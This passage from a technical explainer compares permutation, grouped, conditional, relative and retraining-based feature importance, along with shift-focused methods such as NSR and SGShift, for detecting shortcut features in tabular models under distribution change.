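This is negative whenever b is less than (k − 1)/k of β. With three copies, all of them score below zero once the link loses more than a third of its strength, even if the column is still related to the label in the direction the model learned. The copies of S in environment B have negative log-loss values for the same reason.

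Adding more rows doesn't solve these problems, because the calculations above contain no sampling error. When a feature is strongly correlated with others in the table, a clearly negative importance is evidence that something in the group has changed, but the analyst still has to find out which feature it was.

### Testing for extrapolation

Ordinary correlation coefficients miss some of the affected columns. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that two features can be strongly dependent while their linear correlation is close to zero, and they recommend adding at least one measure that detects non-linear dependence. But even a complete list of dependent features doesn't show how far a particular model has to extrapolate when one of them is shuffled.

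Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, designed a test that measures this directly for random forests. A tree's prediction for a row depends only on the training rows in the same leaf. If those rows are far from the row in question, the tree is extrapolating. The test works as follows:

1. Add a baseline column of random numbers to the table, then train the forest.
2. Shuffle a feature. For each row, compute the average distance to the training rows that share its leaves across all the trees.
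3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline column, which is independent of every other feature.
4. Average the row-by-row differences between the two distances.
5. Randomly swap the two distances within each row's pair, many times over, and record how often the average difference is more extreme than the real one. This share is the p-value.

A low p-value means that shuffling the feature moves rows further from the training data than shuffling an independent column does.

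Foote and Krizanc first tested TRIP on simulated tables with eight features and 500 rows. When two features had a correlation of 0.75 and the rest were independent, the p-values for the correlated pair were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the medians for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also worked when the two features were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but completely dependent.

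In another simulation, six of the eight features formed two groups of three. When the correlation within both groups was 0.75, permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, but conditional importance, which preserves a feature's dependence on the others, ranked them first. When the correlation within one group was only 0.25, permutation barely inflated that group's importances, and the middle half of the group's p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.7. Foote and Krizanc advise against a strict p-value cut-off of 0.05, because mild extrapolation can change the order of features with similar importances.

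They also applied the test to 178 Italian wines from three grape varieties, described by 13 features. Proline, flavonoids, colour intensity and alcohol had the largest gaps between permutation and conditional importance, and their p-values were much lower than those of features with small gaps.

These comparisons use conditional importance as the true value, which makes permutation importance look worse than it is. In the first simulation, the label is the sum of the features plus noise, and the two correlated features each have a variance of 1. Under Hooker and Mentch's formulas for linear models, even a model that had learned this sum perfectly would give each of the two a permutation importance of 2 and a conditional importance of 0.875. More than half of the permutation importance would therefore count as inflation without any error in the model's predictions. The low p-values still show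 that rows moved away from the training data, but they don't show that the forest predicted badly on those rows.

TRIP also needs the leaves of a tree-based model, and the baseline column has to be in the table before training, so a hospital can't run it as designed on a classifier already in use. It works poorly in wide tables because distances between rows become more alike as columns are added. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows, the p-values of dependent features rose steadily as the number of features grew from 10 to 250.

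For such tables, Foote and Krizanc combine the columns into a few components, each a weighted sum of some of the original features, and then run the test on the components. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate-cancer dataset to seven components. Three of these had both the lowest p-values and the largest gaps between permutation and conditional importance, but the evidence was weak because there were only 34 test rows. A component's importance also doesn't identify the gene responsible.

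### The case for shuffling anyway

Defenders of ordinary shuffling argue that permutation importance is meant to describe a model, not the world. Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), who extend the method to images in *DEPICT*, accept that correlated features make it a poor guide to associations in the data. But they want to know what a model relies on, and argue that if the model uses only one of two highly correlated features, permutation importance will identify which one.

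That is largely right on source data. The unused feature scores exactly zero, however closely it is correlated with the other. Conditional importance could give both features a value near zero, because each is almost redundant given the other. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) similarly warns that conditional shuffling can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated features.

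The argument also changes how to interpret Hooker and Mentch's simulation. A forest that predicts higher values when x2 rises is using x2, even though x2 has no effect on the label. The importance of x2 is therefore too high as an estimate of the true relationship, but correct as a description of the forest. Hooker and colleagues say explicitly that their criticism concerns estimating the true relationship, which they distinguish from a "model audit" that takes the fitted model as given and summarises its behaviour. A search for shortcut features is an audit in this sense.

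Predictions for strange rows can matter to an auditor because such rows may be common in another environment. In the running example, shuffling S in environment A reproduces environment B exactly, because S is still 1 in half of the rows but is now unrelated to the label and the other features. The accuracy after the shuffle is 0.80, the same as in B. In the readmission example, weekend patients at the first hospital were mostly severe cases. A mild weekend case would be unusual there but ordinary at a hospital with different triage, so the model's behaviour on such rows matters to anyone considering deploying it elsewhere. Molnar and colleagues likewise note that extrapolation can be the right choice for studying how sensitive a model is to a feature outside the data distribution.

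This defence works only when the target could plausibly contain the shuffled combinations. Rows with pregnant men, or with a density that contradicts the width and length recorded beside it, would appear there only by mistake. The defence works partly when the correlation is weaker in the target but still present, say 0.7 instead of 0.9. Shuffling removes the correlation entirely, so many of the shuffled rows will still be more extreme than anything the model will meet in use. An analyst who has unlabelled rows from the target can check whether the combinations created by shuffling occur there.

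The defence does not resolve masking or misplaced blame, because in both cases the importance already describes the model correctly. The classifier with three copies of S would make the same predictions if any one copy were scrambled, which is useful to know if the copies come from separate recording systems that might fail one at a time. But when the link between S and the label breaks, it breaks in all three copies at once. Similarly, scrambling X1 in the target would reduce the linear model's loss by 1.6. The analyst wants to know which feature's link to the label has changed, and that depends on the data as well as the model.

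## Do conditional, grouped and retraining versions fix the correlation problem?

Each version fixes part of the correlation problem. Shuffling correlated columns together reveals reliance that single shuffles miss. Conditional importance replaces a feature with values that suit the rest of the row, which prevents most extrapolation and can attribute a failed link to the right feature. Retraining the model without the feature creates no artificial rows. But conditional importance and retraining both struggle to detect a shortcut that several columns record, because each column makes up for the loss of another and they all score close to zero.

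### Grouped permutation

Grouped permutation measures how much a model relies on everything that a set of columns carries.

1. Measure the dependence between every pair of columns, for instance by rank correlation.
2. Cluster the columns whose dependence exceeds a chosen cut-off.
3. Shuffle all the columns in a cluster by the same reordering of rows, so that values from one row stay together.
4. Subtract the average score after shuffling from the original score, as for a single column.

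For the classifier with three copies of S, this recovers the importances that S had as a single column.

*Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS–WISE photometric classification* (2026) applies the method to a classifier of objects from two sky surveys. Three measures of an object's size had importances of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005, which add up to a third of their importance as a group, 0.0021. Redshift, the stretching of light that indicates distance, had an importance of 0.5312. In a model trained without redshift, the size group's importance was 0.1422, but that figure describes a different model, which relied on size because redshift was missing. The size measures also added no measurable gain once the model had the objects' colours, so the figure doesn't show that they were needed.

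*The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (2025) studies models that add up a separate curve for each feature. In one experiment the label depended only on x, and the researchers varied the correlation between x and a second feature, z. The pair's joint importance stayed constant throughout, but at perfect correlation each feature got half of it. (Permutation importance under squared loss would give each only a quarter.)

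A badly chosen group can hide a shortcut. In environment A, S has a correlation of 0.48 with both C1 and C2, because all three predict the label. A correlation cut-off of 0.4 would put them in one group, with importances of 0.428 in A, 0.30 in B and 0.204 in C. The group's importance is positive in every environment, so it doesn't reveal that S is a shortcut. A group of only S and C1 would score 0.35, 0.15 and 0, because in C the help from C1 exactly cancels the harm from S. Using a high cut-off or grouping columns by what they record, as the astronomers did, reduces this risk.

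### Conditional importance

Conditional importance measures the information a feature adds about the label beyond what all the other columns carry. Strobl and colleagues introduced it in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, where they give the example of hospitals' complication rates, which correlate with death rates because hospitals that treat many serious cases have more of both. A model that already has the severity of illness gains little or nothing from the complication rate.

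Let X_j be the feature, X_−j all the other features and f the model. The replacement X̃_j is a draw from the distribution of X_j given X_−j, made without using the label:

conditional importance of j = E[ L(f(X̃_j, X_−j), Y) ] − E[ L(f(X_j, X_−j), Y) ]

Strobl and colleagues approximate such draws with the forest itself. A tree's split points on the other features divide the table into cells, and the method shuffles the feature only within each cell. It then averages the fall in out-of-bag accuracy over the trees. To limit the number of cells, they condition only on features whose correlation with the shuffled one is at least 0.2.

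In their simulation, four features had correlations of 0.9 with one another and the other eight were independent. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features. The conditional version gave almost the same scores to correlated and independent features with equally large coefficients, which the researchers count as a success. But with full conditioning and squared loss, a correlated feature in a linear model would get only about 13% of the importance of its independent counterpart, because only about 13% of its variance is left once the other three are known. The grid evidently conditions only partly. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* adds that with many features to condition on, the cells must be large enough to hold several rows, and shuffling within them can still cause a lot of extrapolation.

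Ewald and colleagues show that if a feature's conditional importance is non-zero, the feature is associated with the label given all the other features. This holds for any model, even a poor one, so it also holds for a source model on target data, provided that the replacement values come from the correct distribution.

### How conditioning corrects misplaced blame

The previous section described a linear model that predicts X1 + 2X2 in a target environment where the label is X1 alone. When X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, ordinary shuffling gives X1 an importance of −1.6 and X2 an importance of 0, so the analyst wrongly blames X1, which still predicts the label.

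Conditional importance gets this right. Let the model predict g + βx, where g depends only on the other features. Split x into m, its average value given those features, and a remainder u. A conditional draw keeps m and replaces u with a fresh draw of the remainder. The same algebra as for ordinary shuffling then gives

conditional importance = 2β Cov(Y, u) = 2βb_uV_u

where V_u is the variance of u and b_u is the slope of the label on u. The model's errors on the other features drop out because u is uncorrelated with anything those features determine. In the example, V_u is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for both features. X1 gets 2 × 1 × 1 × 0.19 = 0.38, and X2 gets 0 because its slope is now zero. If the model predicts 4X1 + 2X2 and the target label is 4X1 − 2X2, the importances are 6.08 and −1.52, so the negative value again belongs to the feature whose link reversed.

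### Why copies of a shortcut disappear

Conditional importance fails when columns are duplicated. If another column is an exact copy of x, it determines x completely, so V_u in the same formula is zero and every conditional draw equals the original value. The importance is then exactly zero for any model, score or environment, so each copy of S scores zero in A, B and C.

Conditional importance is also close to zero for columns that are nearly copies of each other. Suppose two columns each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.99, and a linear model trained on them gives each a coefficient of 0.5. On source data, each column has a conditional importance of 0.01, while shuffling both together gives an importance of 1.99.

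Ewald and colleagues produced this effect in an experiment with 10,000 rows. The label was X4 + X5 + X4X5 plus noise, and X3 was a close copy of X4. Conditional importance and LOCO both picked out X5 but missed X4, although the label depended directly on X4. Conditioning did prevent a different error. X1 and X2 were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the label, but a linear model with interactions had learned 0.36X1 − 0.36X2, which almost cancels on real rows. Ordinary permutation importance flagged both features for that model, while conditional importance flagged neither.

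A low score may correct an error or miss a feature the model uses, depending on the purpose of the test. HiDimStat's *Pitfalls of Permutation Feature Importance (PFI) on the California Housing Dataset* adds a column to house-price data that is the sum of three existing columns plus noise. In a neural network trained on the table, the new column had significant permutation importance but no significant conditional importance. The page presents the permutation result as a false discovery, but for an auditor it is correct, because the network does use the column.

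*The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* likewise concludes that whether higher scores for correlated features count as bias depends on the application. In genetics, for example, these higher scores can help locate the relevant variant.

### Generating the replacements

Residual shuffling is the simplest method that works with any model. The analyst predicts the feature from the other columns by regression, shuffles the residuals among the rows and adds them back to the predictions. Fisher and colleagues proposed it as part of their conditional version of model reliance. According to *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), it requires the residual to be independent of the other features. This assumption holds if the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, but it is restrictive in general. For instance, if predictions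 of blood pressure are much less accurate for old patients than for young ones, the young patients will receive residuals that are too large.

Residual shuffling can also produce impossible values. If a feature lies between 0 and 1, a prediction of 0.97 plus a residual of 0.1 gives 1.07. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by working with ranks:

1. Replace each value with the normal score of the same rank, so that the column's median becomes 0 and its extremes lie in the tails of a normal distribution.
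2. Predict the feature's normal scores from those of the other features.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale by rank.

Every replacement value then stays within the range of the real column. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the columns are jointly normal after each is converted to normal scores. Each column can have a distribution of any shape, but some kinds of dependence, such as a U-shaped relationship between two columns, break the assumption.

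They tested the method on Hooker and Mentch's simulation, with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2. Ordinary shuffling inflated the importance of these two features for random forests. With the new method, the estimates for linear models and neural networks were close to the true conditional values, while those for forests varied more. However, the true values are 0.033 for x1 and x2 and 0.176 for x3, x4 and x5, even though all five features have a coefficient of 1. x1 and x2 even rank below x7, which has half the coefficient and a true value of 0.044. Hooker and Mentch treated the order of the coefficients as the correct ranking, and by that standard even perfect conditional importances rank the features incorrectly.

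A feature's importance can depend heavily on the method. In a linear model with interactions for Boston house prices, the share of land zoned for large plots had an importance of about 220 under ordinary shuffling, more than twice the variance of the prices. The Gaussian method reduced it to 0.72, while a second method, which generates knockoffs from the normal scores, gave 54. These two methods have guarantees under the same assumption and should estimate the same quantity when it holds, so the 75-fold difference suggests that the assumption fails for these data or that 506 rows are too few.

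Knockoffs are synthetic columns that must meet a stricter condition than other conditional draws. Swapping any set of real columns with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged. This property supports methods that limit the share of false discoveries, but it makes knockoffs hard to construct. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) points out that analysts must also refit a knockoff sampler whenever they change the set of features to condition on.

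That paper instead uses a learned sampler, which estimates the joint distribution once and can then condition on any subset of features. Such samplers handle tables that mix numbers and categories, but they need more computing time and memory. In an example from Burk and colleagues, one replaced a penguin's body mass of 3,750 grams with 4,298, given its island and all its other features. Their Gaussian sampler is faster but suits only continuous columns. On bicycle-rental data with categories coded as numbers, two packages that both used Gaussian samplers gave conflicting results for the conditional importance of the year and of working days.

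### Relative importance

*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) lets the analyst choose a set of variables, G, to condition on. The feature's replacement values keep its dependence on G and break its other links, so the score measures what the feature contributes beyond G. An empty G gives ordinary permutation importance, and a G with all the other features gives conditional importance.

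G can include variables the model never had, so the method is useful for environment-specific features. In one of König and colleagues' simulations, a variable C influences the label and the features X2 and X3, but is missing from the training table. X1 and X2 also affect the label, while X3 is related to it only through C. X1 is independent of C. The fitted linear model gives X1, X2 and X3 coefficients of 1.0, 1.17 and 0.67. Based on these coefficients and the simulation's design, the ordinary importances should be about 2.0, 5.4 and 1.1. Relative to C, they should be 2.0, 2.3 and 0, which matches the pattern König and colleagues report.

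If C is a site code, X3 is a column that helps only because it reveals the site. Shuffling within each hospital and pooling the results gives exactly the importance relative to the site code. König and colleagues prove that if adding a variable to G changes a feature's score, the feature depends on that variable given the rest of G. Someone who has deleted the site code can therefore find other columns through which the model still uses the site by comparing shuffling across all hospitals with shuffling within each one.

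Relative importance doesn't solve the problem of copies on its own. Even when the analyst leaves the other copies of S out of G, they stay in the model's input and still mask the one being replaced. The analyst has to replace all three copies together, conditional on C1 and C2 if desired, which the software by Burk and colleagues allows. The choice of G also matters, because conditioning on a variable that both the feature and the label influence can create an association between the feature and the label.

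### Retraining without the feature

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) trains a second model, f_−j, by the same method but without feature j:

LOCO of j = E[ L(f_−j(X_−j), Y) ] − E[ L(f(X), Y) ]

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance measures how much worse the training method would do without a column. It does this by training a second model without that column. The second model may use the remaining columns quite differently, so LOCO doesn't measure how much the original model relies on the column.

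On source data, LOCO and conditional importance are closely related. *A principled framework for comparing Variable Importance* (Reyero Lobo, 2025) shows that under squared loss, LOCO is half the conditional importance if both models are the best possible. The factor of two again comes from the wrong values that replacement adds. In the paper's experiments, retraining gave less reliable estimates than conditional replacement.

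On target data, LOCO and permutation importance can differ greatly. If the analyst retrains the running example's classifier in A without S and tests both classifiers in each environment, the LOCO of S under accuracy is 0.128 in A, 0 in B and −0.096 in C, the same as its permutation importance. Under log loss, it is 0.181 in A, −0.276 in B and −0.619 in C. The negative value in B reflects the harm from a vanished link, which permutation importance misses.

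Retraining in the target shows whether S carries information there, not whether the source model uses that information correctly. In C, the best classifier with S reverses S's vote and scores 0.896, while the best one without S scores 0.80. The LOCO of S is therefore 0.096, which is positive even though S is damaging the source model. For an audit, both models should be trained on source data.

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance can't expose a shortcut feature S when the data contain three copies of it. A classifier retrained without one copy makes the same predictions from the other two, so LOCO importance is zero on any test data. Leave-one-group-out drops all three copies before retraining, and gives the same importance values as LOCO would if S appeared only once.

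### The methods side by side

Burk and colleagues apply several methods to a simulated table of 5,000 rows in which the label is 2x1 + x3 plus a little noise. The feature x2 is correlated with x1 at 0.8 but has no effect of its own, and x4 is noise. The scores below come from random forests and are comparable only within a column.

| Feature | Permutation importance | Conditional importance (knockoffs) | LOCO |
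|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6.67 | 3.06 | 0.753 |
| x2 | 0.152 | 0.0036 | 0.0023 |
| x3 | 1.82 | 1.87 | 0.498 |
| x4 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.0041 |

Conditioning more than halves the score of x1 and almost eliminates that of x2, while the score of x3, which is independent of the other features, hardly changes. LOCO gives x4 a tiny but highly significant score, even though x4 is noise. The forest's default settings probably explain this. At each split, the software tries a number of features equal to the square root of the total, rounded down, which is two for four columns but one for three. Dropping any column therefore produces a weaker forest, and the LOCO score for that column includes the difference.

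### Statistical guarantees

*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) explains why the usual t-test is invalid for both conditional importance and LOCO. A well-trained model learns to ignore a feature that adds nothing, so the differences in loss shrink towards zero along with their variance, and the normal approximation fails. Existing corrections artificially increase the variance or split the data further, and both make real effects harder to detect.

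Their own test compares the model's loss under two replacements for each value of a feature. One replacement comes from a regression on the other features, and the other from a regression on the other features and the label, with shuffled residuals added to both. If the feature adds no information about the label, the two regressions are the same and either replacement is equally likely to give the larger loss. A sign test or a Wilcoxon test can check for an imbalance. The method works with any trained model and needs no separate test set. In simulations with 300 rows and 50 features, it found more of the relevant features than methods that split the data.

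The exact guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the true regressions. When the regressions are estimated, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two distributions of losses converge as the sample grows, but that the signs remain balanced is partly conjecture. They also assume, as is standard, that no feature is a function of the others, which rules out exact copies of a shortcut.

If a source model is tested in a target where the link between S and the label has vanished, the model still relies on S, so the differences in loss keep their variance and the t-test's main flaw disappears. But the sampler matters more. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the error from an imperfect sampler is roughly the sampler's error multiplied by the model's sensitivity to the feature. Both factors shrink for a useless feature in the source as the data grow, but the model's sensitivity to a shortcut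 stays large in the target, so only a better sampler reduces the error there. The analyst should also use a two-sided test in the target, because a reversed link pushes the difference between the two replacements' losses in the opposite direction.

### Should the sampler come from the source or the target?

Relationships among features can differ between environments, so a sampler fitted in A may generate the wrong values for C. The HiDimStat example fits one sampler on evaluation rows and another on training rows. The choice of rows makes little difference within one environment, but under a shift the importance scores from the two samplers measure different things.

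| | A (source) | B (target) | C (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, accuracy: ordinary shuffle | 0.078 | 0.150 | 0.204 |
| C1, accuracy: sampler from the same environment | 0.066 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
| C1, accuracy: sampler from A | 0.066 | 0.185 | 0.273 |
| S, log loss: ordinary shuffle | 0.457 | 0 | −0.343 |
| S, log loss: sampler from the same environment | 0.414 | 0 | −0.310 |
| S, log loss: sampler from A | 0.414 | −0.043 | −0.386 |

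A target sampler measures what the feature adds to the model's predictions in the target, beyond the other columns there. König and colleagues prove that the score is zero if the feature adds no information about the label once the conditioning variables are known and has no other dependencies for the replacements to break. Correct replacements then leave the joint distribution, and therefore the loss, unchanged. S therefore scores exactly zero in B.

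A source sampler combines the target's labels and other features with the source's relationship between those features and the replaced one, a mixture that exists in neither environment. In B, it makes S agree with C1 and C2 again whenever those two agree, which improves the probabilities and gives S a score of −0.043. This score reflects how the model would do in the target if the column still related to the other features as it did in the source, but an analyst could mistake it for a slight reversal. Zhang and colleagues build such mixtures deliberately, by reweighting source rows, to find out which change in the distribution lowers a model's performance.

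A separate sampler for each environment is the better default for finding shortcuts. Fitting one requires no labels, so a hospital can use patients whose outcomes are still unknown. The target sample may still be too small to fit a good sampler. Changes in the score also need careful interpretation, because the unexplained variance V_u in the formula 2βb_uV_u depends on the environment. If a feature's correlation with another falls from 0.9 to 0.5, V_u rises from 0.19 to 0.75 and the importance almost quadruples, even if the feature's link to the label is the same.

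### Which version answers which question

An auditor looking for shortcuts can start with grouped permutation in each environment, then use conditional importance to find which individual feature in a suspicious group has changed.

| Version | Question it answers | Shortcut in one column | Shortcut copied across columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation | How much does this model rely on this column as recorded? | Exposed if its link fails in the target, though correlated features can attract the blame | Often masked |
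| Grouped permutation | How much does this model rely on these columns together? | Exposed, unless the group also contains useful features | Exposed if the group contains every copy |
| Conditional importance | What does this column add to this model beyond all the others? | Exposed, with less risk of misplaced blame | Near zero |
| Relative importance | What does this column add beyond a chosen set of variables? | Exposed, unless the chosen set carries the same information | Often masked, unless the copies are replaced together |
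| LOCO, retrained in the source | How would the training method do without this column? | Exposed, and under log loss even a vanished link can score below zero | Near zero |
| Leave-one-group-out, retrained in the source | How would the training method do without these columns? | Exposed, unless the group also contains useful features | Exposed if the group contains every copy |

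## What do methods built for distribution change add?

A feature's permutation importance can differ between environments because of a change in its own link to the label, in another feature or in the base rate, and the importances alone don't separate these causes. Several newer methods model the change between environments directly. They can narrow down the cause, but each assumes that only certain kinds of change have occurred.

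| Method | Result | Target labels | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised Sensitivity Ratio | A score for how much the model's sensitivity to each feature varies between environments | Not needed | Only spurious features change their distributions |
| SGShift | A short list of features whose links to the label have changed | Needed | A simple correction with few features adapts the source model to the target |
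| Shapley division | Each shifted distribution's share of the performance drop | Needed | The analyst knows the causal graph |
| Explanatory Performance Estimation | Each feature's share of an estimated performance drop | Not needed | Rows keep their labels when their features shift |

### The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio

Vlontzos and colleagues designed the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR) for models that are already trained. The calculation for a feature j is as follows:

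1. Choose one environment as the reference.
2. In every other environment e, replace the feature's values with random draws from the reference environment's column, leaving the other features alone.
3. Average the absolute change in the model's output. This is the model's sensitivity to the feature in e.
4. Divide the variance of these sensitivities across environments by the square of their mean.

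sensitivity_j(e) = E[ |f(X′_j, X_−j) − f(X_j, X_−j)| ]

NSR_j = Var_e(sensitivity_j) / (mean_e(sensitivity_j))²

The NSR is a squared coefficient of variation. Suppose a linear model gives a feature a weight of 1, and the feature has a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. Its means in two environments are 1 and 2 above its mean in the reference. The sensitivities are then 1.40 and 2.10, and the NSR is 0.040. If all three means were equal, both sensitivities would be 1.13 and the NSR would be zero.

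Vlontzos and colleagues prove that NSR separates stable from spurious features exactly for linear models under these conditions:

- The label depends on the stable features in the same way in every environment.
- The stable features have the same distribution in every environment, while the means of the spurious features shift.
- There are at least three environments, and their shifts from the reference are not all the same size.
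- The model gives every feature some weight.

The size of the weight cancels out of the ratio, so the NSR for a linear model depends only on the data, and an analyst could compute it without the model. Vlontzos and colleagues consider this cancellation a strength, because a spurious feature with a small weight still stands out. But a high value shows that a feature's distribution shifts between environments, not that the model relies on the feature much. In the data the theory describes, the label depends only on the stable features and noise, so a least-squares model trained on enough rows would hardly use the spurious features.

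NSR uses no labels, so it can't detect a change in a feature's link to the label unless the model's outputs also respond differently. In the running example, it makes C1 look spurious instead of S. Replacing S with draws from A changes the majority vote in 16% of rows in both B and C, so S has an NSR of zero. Replacing C1 changes the vote in 25% of rows in B and 34% in C, because C2 and S disagree more often in C. This gives C1 an NSR of 0.023.

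Permutation importance, in turn, can miss the changes NSR was designed to detect. In NSR's setting, a spurious feature's mean changes between environments, but its variance and its slope with the label do not. Its importance in a linear model, 2βbV, is therefore the same in every environment, even though the shifted mean adds an error to every prediction.

### When the ratio fails

With only two environments there is a single sensitivity, which has no variance, so NSR is zero for every feature. NSR is also zero if all the other environments are equally far from the reference, for example with shifts of 1 and −1 around a reference of 0. In simulations with this pattern, the AUROC for telling spurious from stable features was 0.584, and it fell to 0.318 when the shifts were five times as large. Changing the −1 to −0.4 restored perfect separation. Another remedy, which the paper suggests, is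 to use each environment as the reference in turn and keep the highest ratio. If a feature shifts across three or more environments, the other environments can't be equally far from the reference for every choice of reference.

Small shifts are hard to detect because the NSR shrinks with roughly the fourth power of the shift. If the means in the earlier example were 0.1 and 0.2 from the reference instead of 1 and 2, the NSR would be about 2,900 times smaller.

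A feature that mixes stable and spurious information also gets a lower ratio. According to the paper, a half-and-half mixture has a sixteenth of the ratio of a purely spurious feature. But that figure comes from a limit for features that are almost entirely stable, and the slope measured in the paper's simulations implies about a sixth.

The opposite error occurs when a stable feature's distribution shifts. If one hospital has older patients than another, age can have a high NSR even if its link to the outcome is the same at both.

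### Comparison with invariant risk minimization and invariant causal prediction

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) and invariant causal prediction (ICP) also use several environments to find stable relationships, but they work during training. IRM adds a penalty to the training loss that favours a predictor that is optimal in every environment. ICP searches for sets of features that give the same distribution of prediction errors in every environment.

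Vlontzos and colleagues turned each into a score for a single feature and worked out when it detects a spurious one. If β_e is the feature's shift in environment e, NSR needs the distances |β_e − β_ref| to vary, IRM needs β_e² to vary, and ICP needs only β_e to vary. They tested the scores on two sets of three environments, with the last as the reference:

| Shifts | AUROC of NSR | AUROC of IRM score | AUROC of ICP score |
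|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

ICP's condition holds whenever NSR's or IRM's does, so only NSR and IRM are incomparable, although the paper describes all three conditions that way. ICP's score did poorly because a variance estimated from so few environments is very noisy. NSR's failure in the first row depends on the choice of reference. With the first environment as the reference, the other two are at distances of 2 and 1, so NSR would detect the feature. These are scores for single features, so the results are only weak evidence about IRM as a training method or about a full ICP search.

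### How well does the ratio work?

NSR separated the features perfectly in all 30 runs on synthetic data with at least five environments and shifts at least as large as the spread within each environment. With ten environments, its AUROC was at least 0.992 for five types of model. The random forest needed settings chosen to keep the stable features from taking over all the splits.

The results on real data are much weaker. The main test used 17,379 hours of records from a bicycle-sharing scheme. The model predicts the number of rentals, which is a regression task, so the result is only indirect evidence about classifiers. The researchers split the records into five environments by month and used domain knowledge to label eight of the 12 features as causal. Precision at 7 is the share of causal features among the seven that a method ranks as most likely to be causal. A random ranking would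 score 8/12, or 0.67, on average.

| Method | Precision at 7 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NSR of permutation importance | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| NSR of SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| NSR of a linear model | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Random ranking | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Variance of permutation importance, without normalisation | 0.61 | not reported |
| Coefficients of LASSO, a linear model that drops weak features | 0.58 | 0.51 |

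A precision of 0.75 means 5.25 causal features in the top seven, about half a feature more than the 4.67 expected by chance. The paper says that NSR recovers six of the eight causal features, which doesn't match the 5.25 figure. NSR's 17-point lead over LASSO is also less impressive than it sounds, because LASSO did worse than chance.

The permutation version trains a separate random forest in each environment, so it doesn't test a fixed model. The data also break one of the method's assumptions, because temperature is labelled as a causal feature but its mean differs by 6.2 to 9.4 °C between environments.

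A significance test on the same data made four false negatives and no false positives. That makes 8 of 12 classifications correct, but the paper reports 10. If a false negative means a spurious feature that the test missed, the test missed all four spurious features.

On a second dataset, on wine quality, the permutation version had a precision at 7 of 0.57, compared with 6/11, or 0.55, by chance. Its AUROC was 0.49.

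The normalisation is still useful because important features tend to have importances that vary more in absolute terms, and dividing by the squared mean corrects for this. For the frozen classifier's permutation importances in A, B and C, the ratio is 74 for S and 0.13 for C1, so it ranks the features correctly when the importances are computed with labels. But the ratio is unstable when the mean is near zero. A useless feature whose importance varies slightly around zero by chance could score higher than S, so the analyst should first check that the model relies on the feature in the source.

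### SGShift: finding the links that changed

SGShift, the method Lyu and colleagues use to explain concept shift, estimates how the source model would have to change to fit the target:

1. Freeze the source model and compute its output for each labelled target row, using log-odds for a classifier.
2. Add a correction to this output, by default a weighted sum of the features.
3. Fit the correction's weights to the target labels, with a penalty on their total absolute size that sets unnecessary weights to zero.
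4. List the features whose weights are not zero.

target log-odds = h(X) + δ_1X_1 + … + δ_pX_p

Here h is the source model and the δs are the weights of the correction. In the running example, with feature values coded as −1 and 1, the source model gives C1 and C2 weights of 1.39 and S a weight of 2.20. In C, the correct weight for S is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. With enough rows, SGShift would estimate a correction of −3.58 for S and none for C1 or C2, so it would not flag C1, whose permutation importance rose only because S's association with the label had reversed.

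SGShift also identifies the right feature, X2, in the earlier linear example, where the model predicts X1 + 2X2 but the target label is X1 alone. The correction that fits the target is −2X2. If the table has three copies of S, the penalty is the same however the correction of −3.58 is split among them, so at least one copy gets a non-zero weight.

However, a flagged feature isn't necessarily a shortcut, because a feature that the source model ignores will also get a non-zero weight if it predicts the label only in the target. Permutation importance on source data can show whether the source model relied on the feature.

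The correction may also fix mistakes the source model already made in the source environment. A variant called SGShift-A fits one correction shared by both environments and another for the target alone, and flags only features in the second. SGShift-K adds a synthetic knockoff of each feature and flags the feature only if its weight clearly exceeds its knockoff's. This limits false discoveries, but a feature that exactly copies another column has a knockoff identical to itself, so SGShift-K can't flag duplicated shortcuts.

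Lyu and colleagues tested SGShift on three health datasets, generating new labels so that they knew which links between features and labels had changed. They compared it with three methods that train separate models on the source and target data and then look for differences. The table gives results for changes in a few features, when the classifier was a different type of model from the one that generated the labels.

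| Dataset | AUROC, best of the three other methods | AUROC, SGShift | AUROC, SGShift-K | Changed features found by SGShift-K with false discoveries controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 21% |
| COVID-19 hospitalisation | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 74% |
| Hospital costs of critically ill patients | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 91% |

SGShift-K ranks the features well, but controlling false discoveries can make it miss features that changed, as the diabetes result shows. On the hospital-cost data, it found more than half of the changed features with 100 labelled target rows and over 85% with 500, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The simulations suit SGShift because the researchers changed the labels by adding a function of the chosen features to the model's output, which is how SGShift models a shift. The study didn't compare SGShift with permutation importance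 on a frozen model, so it doesn't show how much SGShift improves on that method.

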